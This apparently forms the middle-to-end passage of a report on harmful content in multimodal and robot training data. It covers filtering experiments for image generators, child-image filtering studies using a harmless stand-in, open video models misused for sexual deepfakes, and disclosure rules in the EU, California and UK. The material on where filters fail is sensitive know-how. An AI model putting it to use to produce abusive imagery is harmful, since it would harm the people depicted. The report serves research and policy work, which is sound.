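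Adding more than two billion multilingual pairs therefore barely changed who appears in LAION-5B. If a model's gender stereotypes come from who appears in its training data, training on both the English and multilingual parts instead of only the English one should barely change them. But the audit counted faces without checking which words appeared with them, so a word such as "criminal" could still be associated with different people in the two parts. The audit also didn't cover LAION-400M. Counting who appears with "criminal" in LAION-400M and in LAION-2B-en would show whether the data changed in a way that could help explain the jump in ViT-L/14.

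## What happens when harmful data is filtered out before training

Removing harmful images before training makes an image generator less likely to produce them on request, but does not make it safe. In the most controlled experiment so far, a model trained on a dataset with 9.6% unsafe images gave unsafe results for 26.4% of test prompts. When the same model was trained without any images flagged as unsafe, the figure was 16.6%. Filtering experiments are the closest thing to a causal test of whether the harmful share matters, because researchers change the share and keep the rest of the training the same.

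### OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2

In 2022, OpenAI used classifiers to remove graphic violence and sexual content from the hundreds of millions of captioned web images it had collected for DALL·E 2. It set the classifiers to miss as few of these images as possible. They removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break the company's rules.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the filtered version generally produced less explicit or graphic content when prompted for it, but the company published no rates.

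Filtering also made the model's gender bias worse. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced men almost exclusively. Captions containing "woman" became 14% less common after filtering, and captions containing "man" became 6% less common. OpenAI suggested that web images show women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that its classifiers might also be biased. The two percentages imply that the ratio of "woman" to "man" captions fell by only about 9%, which seems too little to explain the change in the CEO images. The loss of women may have been larger among training images of CEOs.

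OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. A small classifier estimated whether an image was more typical of the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and the weight was the ratio of the two probabilities:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 4, as if the model trained on it four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. After further training with the weights, the filtered model also behaved more like the unfiltered one on the biased prompts.

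OpenAI loosened the filters for DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. The company also relied on safeguards outside the image model, such as ChatGPT's refusals.

### Seven datasets with different unsafe shares

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same image generator on seven datasets, each time from scratch except for a ready-made text encoder. Their original collection had 7.94 million images, of which the classifier LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% as unsafe, mostly for weapons, nudity, violence or sexual content. They removed the flagged images to lower the unsafe share to zero, and added copies of the flagged images or used fewer safe ones to raise it.

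Each model then generated pictures for 10,000 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning that they were likely to elicit unsafe images. LlavaGuard judged the results:

| Images in dataset | Unsafe images, including copies | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0% | 25.5% |
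| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

Across the four large datasets, the share of unsafe outputs rose with the share of unsafe training images and then levelled off. Raising the share of unsafe training images from zero to 1.2% added four percentage points to the unsafe output rate, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates from LlavaGuard, but the model trained on filtered data had the fewest unsafe outputs under all four.

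The increase came entirely from adversarial prompts, for which the rate of unsafe outputs rose from 18.3% when no training images were unsafe to 29.2% when 9.6% were. For harmless prompts, the rate was about 1% whatever the training data. Nine in ten prompts were likely to elicit unsafe images, and the model trained on no unsafe images still produced 16.6% unsafe outputs. The paper's description of 20.6% unsafe outputs from 1.2% unsafe training data as a 17-fold amplification is therefore misleading.

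Repeat runs support the main result. The team trained the 0% and 1.2% versions five times each from different random starting points. Unsafe outputs averaged 17.7% for the filtered models and 21.8% for the unfiltered ones, and every filtered model had a lower average than every unfiltered one. The first row and first column of the published results grid are identical for both versions. This looks like a copying error, so the exact averages may be unreliable.

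Filtering reduced some kinds of harm much more than others. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the rise in unsafe outputs between the 0% and 1.2% models. Nudity made up 27.9% of the images and accounted for 1.8 points. Hate and self-harm showed no clear trend, perhaps because they depend more on a scene's meaning than on how any one object looks.

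Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance to real photographs, where lower is better, was 28.1 with filtering and 27.9 without. But the filter removed only 1.2% of the images, so this result is little evidence of how broader filters would affect quality.

### Growing a dataset at a constant unsafe share

Three of the datasets had the same unsafe share but different sizes. The largest had 80 times as many unsafe images as the smallest, yet the share of unsafe outputs fell from 23.5% to 20.6%. Most of the fall came between 100,000 and one million images, and the difference between one million and 7.94 million could be due to chance.

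With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 26.2% of outputs were unsafe when the dataset held one million images and 20.6% when it held 7.94 million. The share of unsafe images therefore mattered more than their number, unlike with the trigger phrases that Souly and colleagues planted in text, where the number mattered more.

The models behind this result all processed the same number of images, 25.6 million counting repeats. A 1.2% unsafe share therefore meant processing unsafe images about 310,000 times, regardless of dataset size. Developers often train for longer on larger datasets, so Friedrich and colleagues tested the effect of longer training by training another model, with a 0.6% unsafe share, for twice the usual time. Its unsafe rate rose only slightly, from 18.4% to 18.8%.

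The team also fitted a curve to the seven results, where p is the unsafe share in percent:

unsafe outputs (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

Suppose a larger scrape raised the unsafe share from 1% to 1.15%, the same relative increase as for hateful captions between the two LAION datasets. The curve predicts that unsafe outputs would rise by about 0.4 percentage points, from 21.3% to 21.8%, which is less than the variation between repeat tests. This estimate is rough because the curve has four adjustable numbers and the experiment tested only four shares, so a close fit was almost guaranteed.

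A bigger uncertainty is whether the results apply to scraped data. The images in all seven datasets were made with AI generators such as FLUX and Midjourney. In Friedrich and colleagues' AI-generated collection, 1.2% of the content was unsafe, and they treat that figure as the natural level in uncurated web data.

### Why unsafe outputs remain

Images that the filter missed explain only a small part of the 16.6% unsafe rate that remained. Keeping only images that four classifiers all labeled safe removed another 14.7% of the dataset but lowered the unsafe rate only to 13.6%. The team also trained a model on 1.49 million real web images from the MONET collection, after removing those that LlavaGuard flagged. Its unsafe rate was higher, at 23.1%. They did not train a matching model on unfiltered real images, so we still don't know how much filtering helps with such data.

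Friedrich and colleagues think the model composes unsafe pictures from individually safe ones, much as a motion model can build a punch from harmless arm movements. Some of the pictures still flagged as unsafe may also be false alarms. LlavaGuard flagged about a third of the filtered model's outputs early in training, when the pictures were still crude, and the team found in another test that visual artefacts could trigger the classifier.

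Changing the text encoder reduced unsafe outputs more than filtering did. With unfiltered data, replacing the standard encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to ignore unsafe concepts, lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 13.0%. Using SafeCLIP with filtered data lowered it to 9.6%. Tripling the size of the image model made almost no difference.

Later training can reduce the benefit of filtering. All seven models produced more unsafe images after the team fine-tuned them on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures. The gap between the models trained with 0% and 9.6% unsafe images narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 points.

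### Whether harmful data can help

Filtering could backfire if a model needs examples of harm to recognise or avoid it. Some evidence from text models supports this. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter language models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the mixture.

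The models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic text but were also better at detecting it. Li and colleagues then steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting their internal activity as they generated text. After steering, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than the one trained only on clean text. The researchers explain that a model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so a developer can suppress it with less damage to the others.

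Nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment on images, sound or video. Friedrich and colleagues' results with SafeCLIP are a partial test, and they suggest the opposite effect. Even with the safer encoder, the model trained on unsafe images produced unsafe images more often than the model trained on filtered data (13.0% versus 9.6%). But swapping an encoder could interact with the training data differently than steering does.

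Developers can also introduce harmful examples after the main training. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) describes a way to retrain a finished CLIP-type model so that it treats unsafe content like a safe counterpart. The retraining reduced unsafe image generation and toxic captions while largely preserving the model's other abilities. A developer could collect a small set of unsafe images for this purpose and store it separately, so the method does not justify leaving such images in the original scrape.

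The case for keeping harmful data may be stronger for models that moderate content than for models that generate it. To test whether filtering makes a model worse at moderation, researchers could train one model on the original LLaVA training set and another on the version from which Alam and colleagues removed toxic images, then compare how well the two identify hateful pictures.

### Filtering out images of children

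Even after known CSAM is removed from its training data, a generator can still combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about adult sexual content. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well this filtering works, using pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for CSAM.

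Researchers filtered two scraped datasets, Conceptual Captions (2.3 million images) and LAION-Face (34.3 million images of people). For each dataset, they trained the main network of a Stable Diffusion model from scratch, once on the filtered data and once on the unfiltered data. The filter used both an AI model, which examined each image and caption, and a long list of words referring to children.

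The filter removed about 27% of each dataset but still missed many images of children. In labelled samples, it caught 94% of such images in Conceptual Captions and 87% in LAION-Face. The team estimates that at least 9,800 remained in the first dataset and 519,000 in the second. These estimates also imply that roughly three-quarters of the images removed from Conceptual Captions showed no child. At a fixed detection rate, the number of missed images grows with the dataset, so a scrape of billions of images would keep millions that show children.

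Filtering made it harder to generate pictures of children wearing glasses, the stand-in for CSAM, but did not prevent it. Human raters' confidence that a picture showed a child wearing glasses fell by more than two points on a seven-point scale, and the children in successful pictures looked seven to eight years older. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filters give limited protection when a company keeps its model on its own servers, and none once the weights are public. They acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than their stand-in, so the results may not carry over exactly.

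The filter also affected harmless subjects. The LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most people photographed in playgrounds are children. Models trained on either filtered dataset drew older-looking mothers. The usual measure of overall image quality mostly showed no significant change, so a developer who checked only that measure would have missed these effects. A filter with fewer false positives removed some side effects but introduced others.

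OpenAI had earlier tried a far broader filter, training a version of GLIDE on data without any people. Its researchers could not get the model to draw people. This is strong protection against harmful images of people, but few users would want an image generator with that limit.

### Open video models and intimate imagery

No published experiment appears to have trained a video generator with and without sexual content, and the available evidence is observational. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied which models people use to make sexual videos, as a proxy for sexual videos of real people made without their consent. They chose ten popular families of video models with public weights and counted search results on Reddit and on Civitai, a site for sharing models and images.

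The Stable Video Diffusion family accounted for 46% of the results on the sexual Reddit forums the team searched, and Alibaba's Wan 2.x family accounted for 40%. Their shares on general forums were lower, at 24% and 16%. On Civitai, Wan 2.x accounted for 94% of the sexual videos, but also for 91% of the others. Alibaba says it filtered all of Wan's training data by NSFW score but gives no details.

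Reported filtering does not predict which video models people use for sexual content. CogVideoX's developer, the only other one to report filtering, did so in an email to the team, and people used CogVideoX relatively little for such videos. But they also seldom used Mochi 1, whose developer reports no filtering. Only two developers report any filtering, and neither explains how strict it was, so the comparison can't show whether filtering works for video.

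Kamachee and colleagues draw their main evidence for data curation from three generations of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The developer, Stability AI, trained the 1.x models on web images that included pornography, then filtered adult content out of the data for 2.x. Its report on the later SDXL does not describe how it handled such content. The team counted sexual images and user-made variants of each generation on Civitai:

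| Generation | Adult content in training data | Hits for sexual images | Sexual variants | Sexual variants per non-sexual variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Included | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The 2.x models have about 200 times fewer sexual variants than the 1.x models, but mostly because the 2.x models were less popular in general. The ratios in the table imply about 76,000 non-sexual variants of 1.x and 930 of 2.x, an 80-fold difference. Relative to non-sexual variants, sexual variants were about two and a half times rarer for 2.x than for 1.x.

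Filtering may have made 2.x unpopular, since some users said they abandoned it because it could not produce sexual images. Others complained that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. The 2.x models have a different text encoder and a higher resolution than the 1.x models, and either change could have affected what people used them for. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in architecture and community preferences may have contributed.

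Comparing models by release date has similar problems. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the rate of unsafe outputs rose by about six percentage points a year. Larger or less carefully filtered datasets could explain the increase, but newer models also produce more realistic images, which could raise the measured rate even if the training data had not changed.

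### Whose images and languages filters remove

Filters not meant for safety also change who appears in a dataset. DataComp's CLIP filter keeps the 30% of image-text pairs whose captions best match their images. Hong and colleagues applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and analysed samples of the results to measure how it affects different groups.

The filter strongly favours English. It kept about 30% of all pairs, including 48% of those with English captions but only about 20% of those with captions in other languages. This raised the English share from 35.5%, in a sample of 100,000 captions, to about 57%. OpenAI trained the filter's CLIP model on English captions, so a Hindi caption may score low only because the model cannot process Hindi.

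Filtering made pictures of women scarcer relative to pictures of men. Among about 11,000 images in which Amazon's face-analysis software found a single face, it labelled 42% more faces male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Images of girls passed the filter more often than images of boys, but images of women over 20 passed less often than images of men of the same age.

Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification" because the filter removed already rare groups at higher rates. The pattern did not hold for every group. When they used CLIP itself to sort faces by race, White faces were by far the most common, but Black faces passed the filter most often and Asian faces least often.

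The filter also changed which words appeared with each gender. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often if they also mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" passed more often if they mentioned women. Girrbach and colleagues found that such pairings predict much of a model's gender bias, so a filter meant to improve caption quality could strengthen stereotypes. Hong and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not prove that the filter rejects pictures because of who is in them, since some groups may appear more often on websites with poor alt-text.

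Reweighting like OpenAI's could offset some of these losses, but only where enough material survives the filter. If ten pictures with captions in a rare language remain, a weight of four makes the model train on those pictures more often but adds no new information about the people who speak the language.

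## Rules and practices for collecting multimodal and robot data

None of the main rules on training data in the EU, the US or the UK requires developers to measure what share of their data is harmful. The EU and California require them to describe where the data came from. US and UK laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) cover illegal images and models built to produce them.

| Rule | What developers must disclose about sources | What it requires on harmful content | Status |
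|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, public summary of training content | Main datasets and most-scraped websites | A general description of how they removed illegal content | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | Sources or owners of datasets | Nothing specific, but they must disclose any cleaning | In force, with an appeal undecided in late November 2026 |
| US federal law on reporting CSAM | Nothing | Reports of CSAM they know about | In force |
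| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Nothing | No models made or adapted to produce CSAM | Passed in April 2026, with this offence not yet in force in August |

### The EU's public summary

The AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

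The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to tick one of three size ranges for each medium, name the large public datasets they used and describe the websites they scraped. They must also list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content taken. They do not have to reveal the exact mix of sources.

The size ranges are too wide to show most growth in dataset size. The top range for images starts at one billion, so LAION-2B-en, LAION-5B and a collection of 100 billion images would all be reported in the same range. The top range for audio starts at one million hours, so it includes both LAION-Audio-XL and private collections at least seventy times as long.

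A developer could also leave out the names of small datasets with a high harmful share, because a public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data the developer used in that medium. NudeNet, the nudity dataset that contained child abuse images, has about 700,000 images. A developer would have to name it only if they used fewer than about 23 million public images in total, and could otherwise give a general description.

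The template's section on illegal content requires developers to describe, in general terms, measures such as blocklists, keywords and classifiers. It specifically mentions CSAM and terrorist content, but developers don't have to report how much they removed or how often their detectors were wrong. More than 99% of the items that Amazon's detector flagged in 2025 were false alarms, but Amazon could describe it in the same words as an accurate detector. The section doesn't cover legal pornography, most insults or demeaning stereotypes.

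The list of domains is the most useful part for an outside auditor, who could sample the listed websites and estimate the share of harmful content on each. But the auditor couldn't calculate the share for the whole dataset without knowing how much data came from each website.

Few developers had published a summary of their training content by early 2026. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They searched before enforcement began, so some of these companies may have published summaries since.

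Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents against up to 242 criteria. The Swiss Apertus models scored 93% for transparency and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33%. In answer to the template's question about public data, Microsoft wrote only that it follows the laws on personal information. The scores measure how well a developer filled in the template, so a developer could score high even if its dataset contained a lot of abusive content. Four of the five documents cover language models. The fifth covers an image generator from Bria AI, which says it trained only on licensed data, so none of the five describes a large image or video scrape.

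### California's training-data law

AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. It covers systems released since 2022, including free ones. The text on FindLaw lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection and whether the data includes personal information, but harmful content is not one of them. Developers must disclose whether they cleaned the data and why, so some may mention a safety filter, but they don't have to report what it removed.

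The law remains in force, but its future depends partly on a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, which argues that forced disclosure violates its freedom of speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, citing the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

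The disclosures so far are broad. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into categories such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. These categories don't show whether a new image model used more scraped data than the last one, let alone whether the share of harmful content rose.

xAI argues that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. A harmful share for the whole dataset would reveal much less, because a developer could publish it without naming any source. Figures for each source would be more informative but would bring the trade-secret dispute back.

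### Screening data and testing models for CSAM

US federal law requires online providers to report CSAM they know about, but not to search for it. A developer that never scans its training data therefore has little to report, while one that scans widely can look worse in public statistics, as Amazon did. Requiring developers to scan scraped images against hash lists would remove the advantage of not scanning. This requirement would work only if companies also had to report how many items they scanned and have people check the matches.

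The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply something made or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not AI developers. It therefore shouldn't apply to a developer whose scraped data happens to contain child abuse images, although older laws on possessing such images still might.

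The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, as the law firm DWF explained in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In August, the official text still marked the image-generator offences as not in force.

The Act also lets the government create a legal defence for approved testers of AI models. Without it, developers who test whether a model can produce CSAM may break the law if it does, so they cannot tell when their safeguards fail, as the minister David Hanson explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). Under the amendments he described, the defence could also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made or shared without consent. Hanson told the House of Lords that testers would have to meet "rigorous conditions", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing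 Bill Debate* (2025).

Approved testing would fill a gap in the evidence, since Creţu and colleagues had to use a harmless stand-in for CSAM. It would also catch a model that can produce CSAM by combining what it learned from legal images, an ability that no hash scan of the training data can detect. But testing measures only what a model produces, so it does not help the people in abuse images that remain in a dataset.

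### Reporting the share for each source

A developer could measure the harmful share of each source separately and repeat the measurement whenever the dataset grows. Suppose a dataset has 90 million clips from a video platform, 0.5% of them harmful, and 10 million from a forum, 5% of them harmful. The overall share is 0.95%. If the developer adds another 20 million clips from the forum, the share rises to about 1.6%, although neither source has become worse. With only the overall share, the developer would see the rise but not its cause, and might tighten every filter when it would be simplest to take less from the forum.

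Most of the work is checking the detector. If people check 400 flagged items from a source, they can estimate the fraction of correct flags to within about five percentage points. For 20 sources that means 8,000 checks, plus a random sample of unflagged items to look for harmful content the detector missed. Any company that trains large models can do this, though it could be a burden for a university group.

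Reports would need to name the detector, its threshold and the definition of harm, because these can affect the measured share of harmful content more than the data does. For example, if the law limited NSFW images to 1% of a dataset, LAION-400M would have passed based on the hand check (0.35%) but failed based on the automatic tags (2.2%).

### Limits on counts and limits on shares

Severe harms need a limit on the number of items, not just their share of the dataset. If a law allowed one CSAM image per million, LAION-5B would have complied, with about 0.4 known matches per million. A better rule would require developers to scan every image against the hash lists and remove every confirmed match. Random sampling can't replace the full scan. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one image in a million is CSAM, someone would have to check about three million random images and find none.

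For diffuse harms such as insults, a limit on the share of harmful content makes more sense than a limit on the number of harmful items, which would penalise a large, fairly clean dataset and let through a small one full of abuse. A developer could meet a limit on the share by adding millions of harmless product photographs, but that might help, since diluting the unsafe images reduced unsafe outputs in Friedrich and colleagues' experiments.

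Some harms fall between the two. An intimate picture posted without consent harms the person in it however large the dataset is, but no hash list covers all such pictures, so a count limit of zero would be impossible to verify. A developer can still avoid websites known for such material, remove pictures on request and report how many requests it received.

### Filtering captions and images together

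If LAION had also removed the hateful captions that get past the image filter in LAION-2B-en, it would have discarded only another quarter of a percent of the dataset.

Filtering images and captions separately can miss a pair that is harmful only in combination. A photograph of a crowd and the caption "time to clean up the streets" are harmless alone, but together they may be a threat against the people pictured. Detecting such pairs requires a model that processes the image and text together. For video, the model must process the pictures, speech and other sounds together.

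Every extra filter also removes harmless material, and earlier filters removed more material involving some groups of people than others. Developers should therefore publish how much each filter removed, broken down by language and apparent gender, as well as the total.

### Datasheets and what they leave out

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) proposed the datasheet, a standard set of questions that a dataset's builders answer about its purpose, contents, collection and upkeep. One question is whether the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening if someone viewed it directly. The answer is yes for almost any large scrape, so the question doesn't help anyone compare two datasets, but a measured share for each kind of harm would.

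Agnew and colleagues found that audio datasets often have very little documentation, and they extended the datasheet format to cover audio. They also built a web tool for exploring the datasets' contents. Because some old audiobooks contain slurs, a useful audio datasheet would describe the text being read aloud as well as how the reading was recorded. It would also identify transcripts generated by speech-recognition models, since these can contain invented passages.

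In *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Sony AI examined the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices. They drew up 143 indicators in categories such as consent, privacy and harmful content. They counted a category as covered if a dataset's documentation addressed even one of its indicators, yet only a few datasets covered consent, privacy or harmful content.

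Documentation for scraped datasets had almost nothing on any ethical topic except ownership and licensing. Documentation for datasets that people recorded directly or through crowdsourcing covered more, though only just over half of the crowdsourced datasets mentioned whether contributors were paid. These figures reflect only what was documented. A builder may have obtained consent without mentioning it, and a line about consent doesn't prove that people understood what they agreed to.

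### Open datasets and outside auditors

Most of the evidence on harmful content in scraped images exists because LAION and CommonPool are open. Birhane and colleagues could compare two LAION datasets without asking permission, and Thiel could search for CSAM that the builders had missed. Nobody outside the company that holds a private scrape can check it this way, and it could be much cleaner or much worse.

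The argument against open datasets is that they spread whatever they contain, as happened with the abuse images in NudeNet. A company that finds CSAM in a private dataset can delete every copy, but the builder of an open dataset can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Links in an open dataset can also lead people to illegal images they would not otherwise have found.

Withdrawing a dataset and releasing a cleaned version, as with Re-LAION-5B, protects only future users. The process works better if builders number their versions, record changes and tell existing users which version to delete. Hutiri and colleagues found that very few datasets documented a way to remove records or retire a version. Screening the data before the first release avoids much of this problem.

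Outside auditors don't always need a public copy of a dataset. A company could let an auditor choose a random sample, run the auditor's classifier on it and return the counts, with a child-protection organisation checking any suspected CSAM. However, the company might show the auditor a cleaner dataset than the one it used. If it published a cryptographic hash of the complete file list before training, the auditor could later check that no files had been removed after the audit was announced. The hash would not prove that the company trained on those files.

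This kind of access is a reasonable compromise for sensitive data, such as video from people's homes. For ordinary web images, an open, screened dataset is better because several teams can check one another's results.

### Personal data in CommonPool

Scraped datasets can also harm people by exposing private information. Hong, Hutson and colleagues searched a sample of about 0.1% of CommonPool and found images of passports, credit cards, driving licences and birth certificates, as well as hundreds of job applications that they could link to real people. Some of these documents revealed health conditions or home addresses.

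CommonPool's builders had used software to detect and blur faces, but the audit estimated that the software missed about 102 million. Even if each of these faces were in a different image, they would appear in less than 1% of the dataset's 12.8 billion images. For privacy, the number matters more than the share, because a stranger's passport is no less exposed when the dataset also contains billions of unrelated images.

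In their audit, Hong, Hutson and colleagues also question the idea that anything on the public web is fair to collect. Someone who posted a CV in 2015 to find a job could not have agreed to its use in training an image generator, since such generators barely existed then. Many privacy laws treat publicly available information more leniently, and the researchers argue that this exception should be narrower for large-scale scraping.

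### Consent and labour in recorded data

Recording new data instead of scraping it avoids some of these problems. The dataset's builders can choose the tasks and scripts, ask for consent, and keep a record of who appears in each clip so that they can delete someone's recordings on request. They can also label a collision in a demonstration the day it happens.

The main drawback of deliberate recording is cost. Paying people $10 an hour to record as much sound as LAION-Audio-XL contains would cost about $14 million in wages, before equipment and checking. Hutiri and colleagues found that most voice datasets under 10 hours were recorded directly, while scraped ones dominated above 1,000 hours. Common Voice is an exception, with more than 30,000 hours from volunteers. Deliberate recording can therefore reach a large scale if the task is simple and people can do it at home, but reading a sentence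 into a microphone is much easier than demonstrating how to repair a sink.

Recorded data also covers less of the world than scraped data. The DROID robot demonstrations cover 564 scenes, which is a lot for a robotics project but far fewer than the number of kitchens shown in YouTube videos. A robot trained only on such data may do badly in homes unlike those scenes, which can also be unsafe.

Consent is harder to obtain when the camera is in a home. The person wearing it can agree to the recording, but a visitor or child who walks past has not agreed to it. Face-blurring software helps, but it will miss some faces. If a 10,000-hour collection showed a bystander's face 5% of the time and the software missed 1% of that footage, five hours of identifiable faces would remain. Letters, screens, family photographs and voices can also identify people.

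Workers who wear cameras face different risks. Video precise enough to train a robot can also show an employer how fast someone works and when they rest. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November 2025 on a man in southern India who folded towels hundreds of times with a camera on his forehead. If he missed a step or took more than a minute, he had to start again.

Employees may also find it hard to refuse to be recorded, because saying no in a factory like those in Egocentric-10K could mean losing shifts or a job. Consent would be more convincing if workers could decline without penalty, received extra pay for the recording and knew who would buy it. The contract could also forbid managers to use the video for discipline. Some workers may worry that they are training their own replacements, which higher pay doesn't resolve.

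None of this makes scraping more ethical than recording new data. Developers who scrape videos usually don't pay the people in them or ask for their consent, and those people may never learn that a developer used their video. A company that records its own data knows whom it is recording, so it can treat them better.

### What a robot developer should check

A developer that adds clean demonstrations to a web-trained model should start by listing every pretrained component, including image encoders, and finding out what data each was trained on. For many components, the developer will find no useful information about the training data.

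The EU's rules may not help much. If a company modifies someone else's general-purpose model so heavily that it becomes the legal provider of the result, its training-data summary need cover only the data used for the modification, with a link to the original model's summary. A robot company could therefore fill in the form correctly while describing only its own demonstrations. If the original model was released before August 2025, its summary may not exist until August 2027. Blankvoort and colleagues found a similar gap in the summary for the language model SmolLM3, which gave no details of the earlier model that SmolLM3 was based on.

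Since the original data is often unavailable, the developer has to test the robot's behaviour instead. One set of tests could follow Hundt and colleagues, who asked a robot to pick out "the criminal" from photographs of faces. The tests should allow the robot to refuse or do nothing, rather than force an offensive choice. Other tests could cover requests to take away someone's mobility aid, and ordinary tasks that become dangerous in context, such as carrying a knife past a child.

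The developer should run these tests before and after training on the demonstrations. Demonstrations usually show a robot carrying out its instructions, so training on them might weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful instructions. Friedrich and colleagues similarly found that image generators produced more unsafe pictures after further training on entirely safe ones. If the budget allows, the developer could also train a different web-trained model on the same demonstrations, which would help show which problems come from the web data.

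Robots should have some safeguards that don't depend on the learned model, such as limits on speed and force, a physical stop button and a separate check for people in the robot's path. These can prevent injuries, but they won't stop a robot from treating people unequally, so the behavioural tests are still necessary. The developer should repeat those tests whenever a supplier updates a pretrained component.
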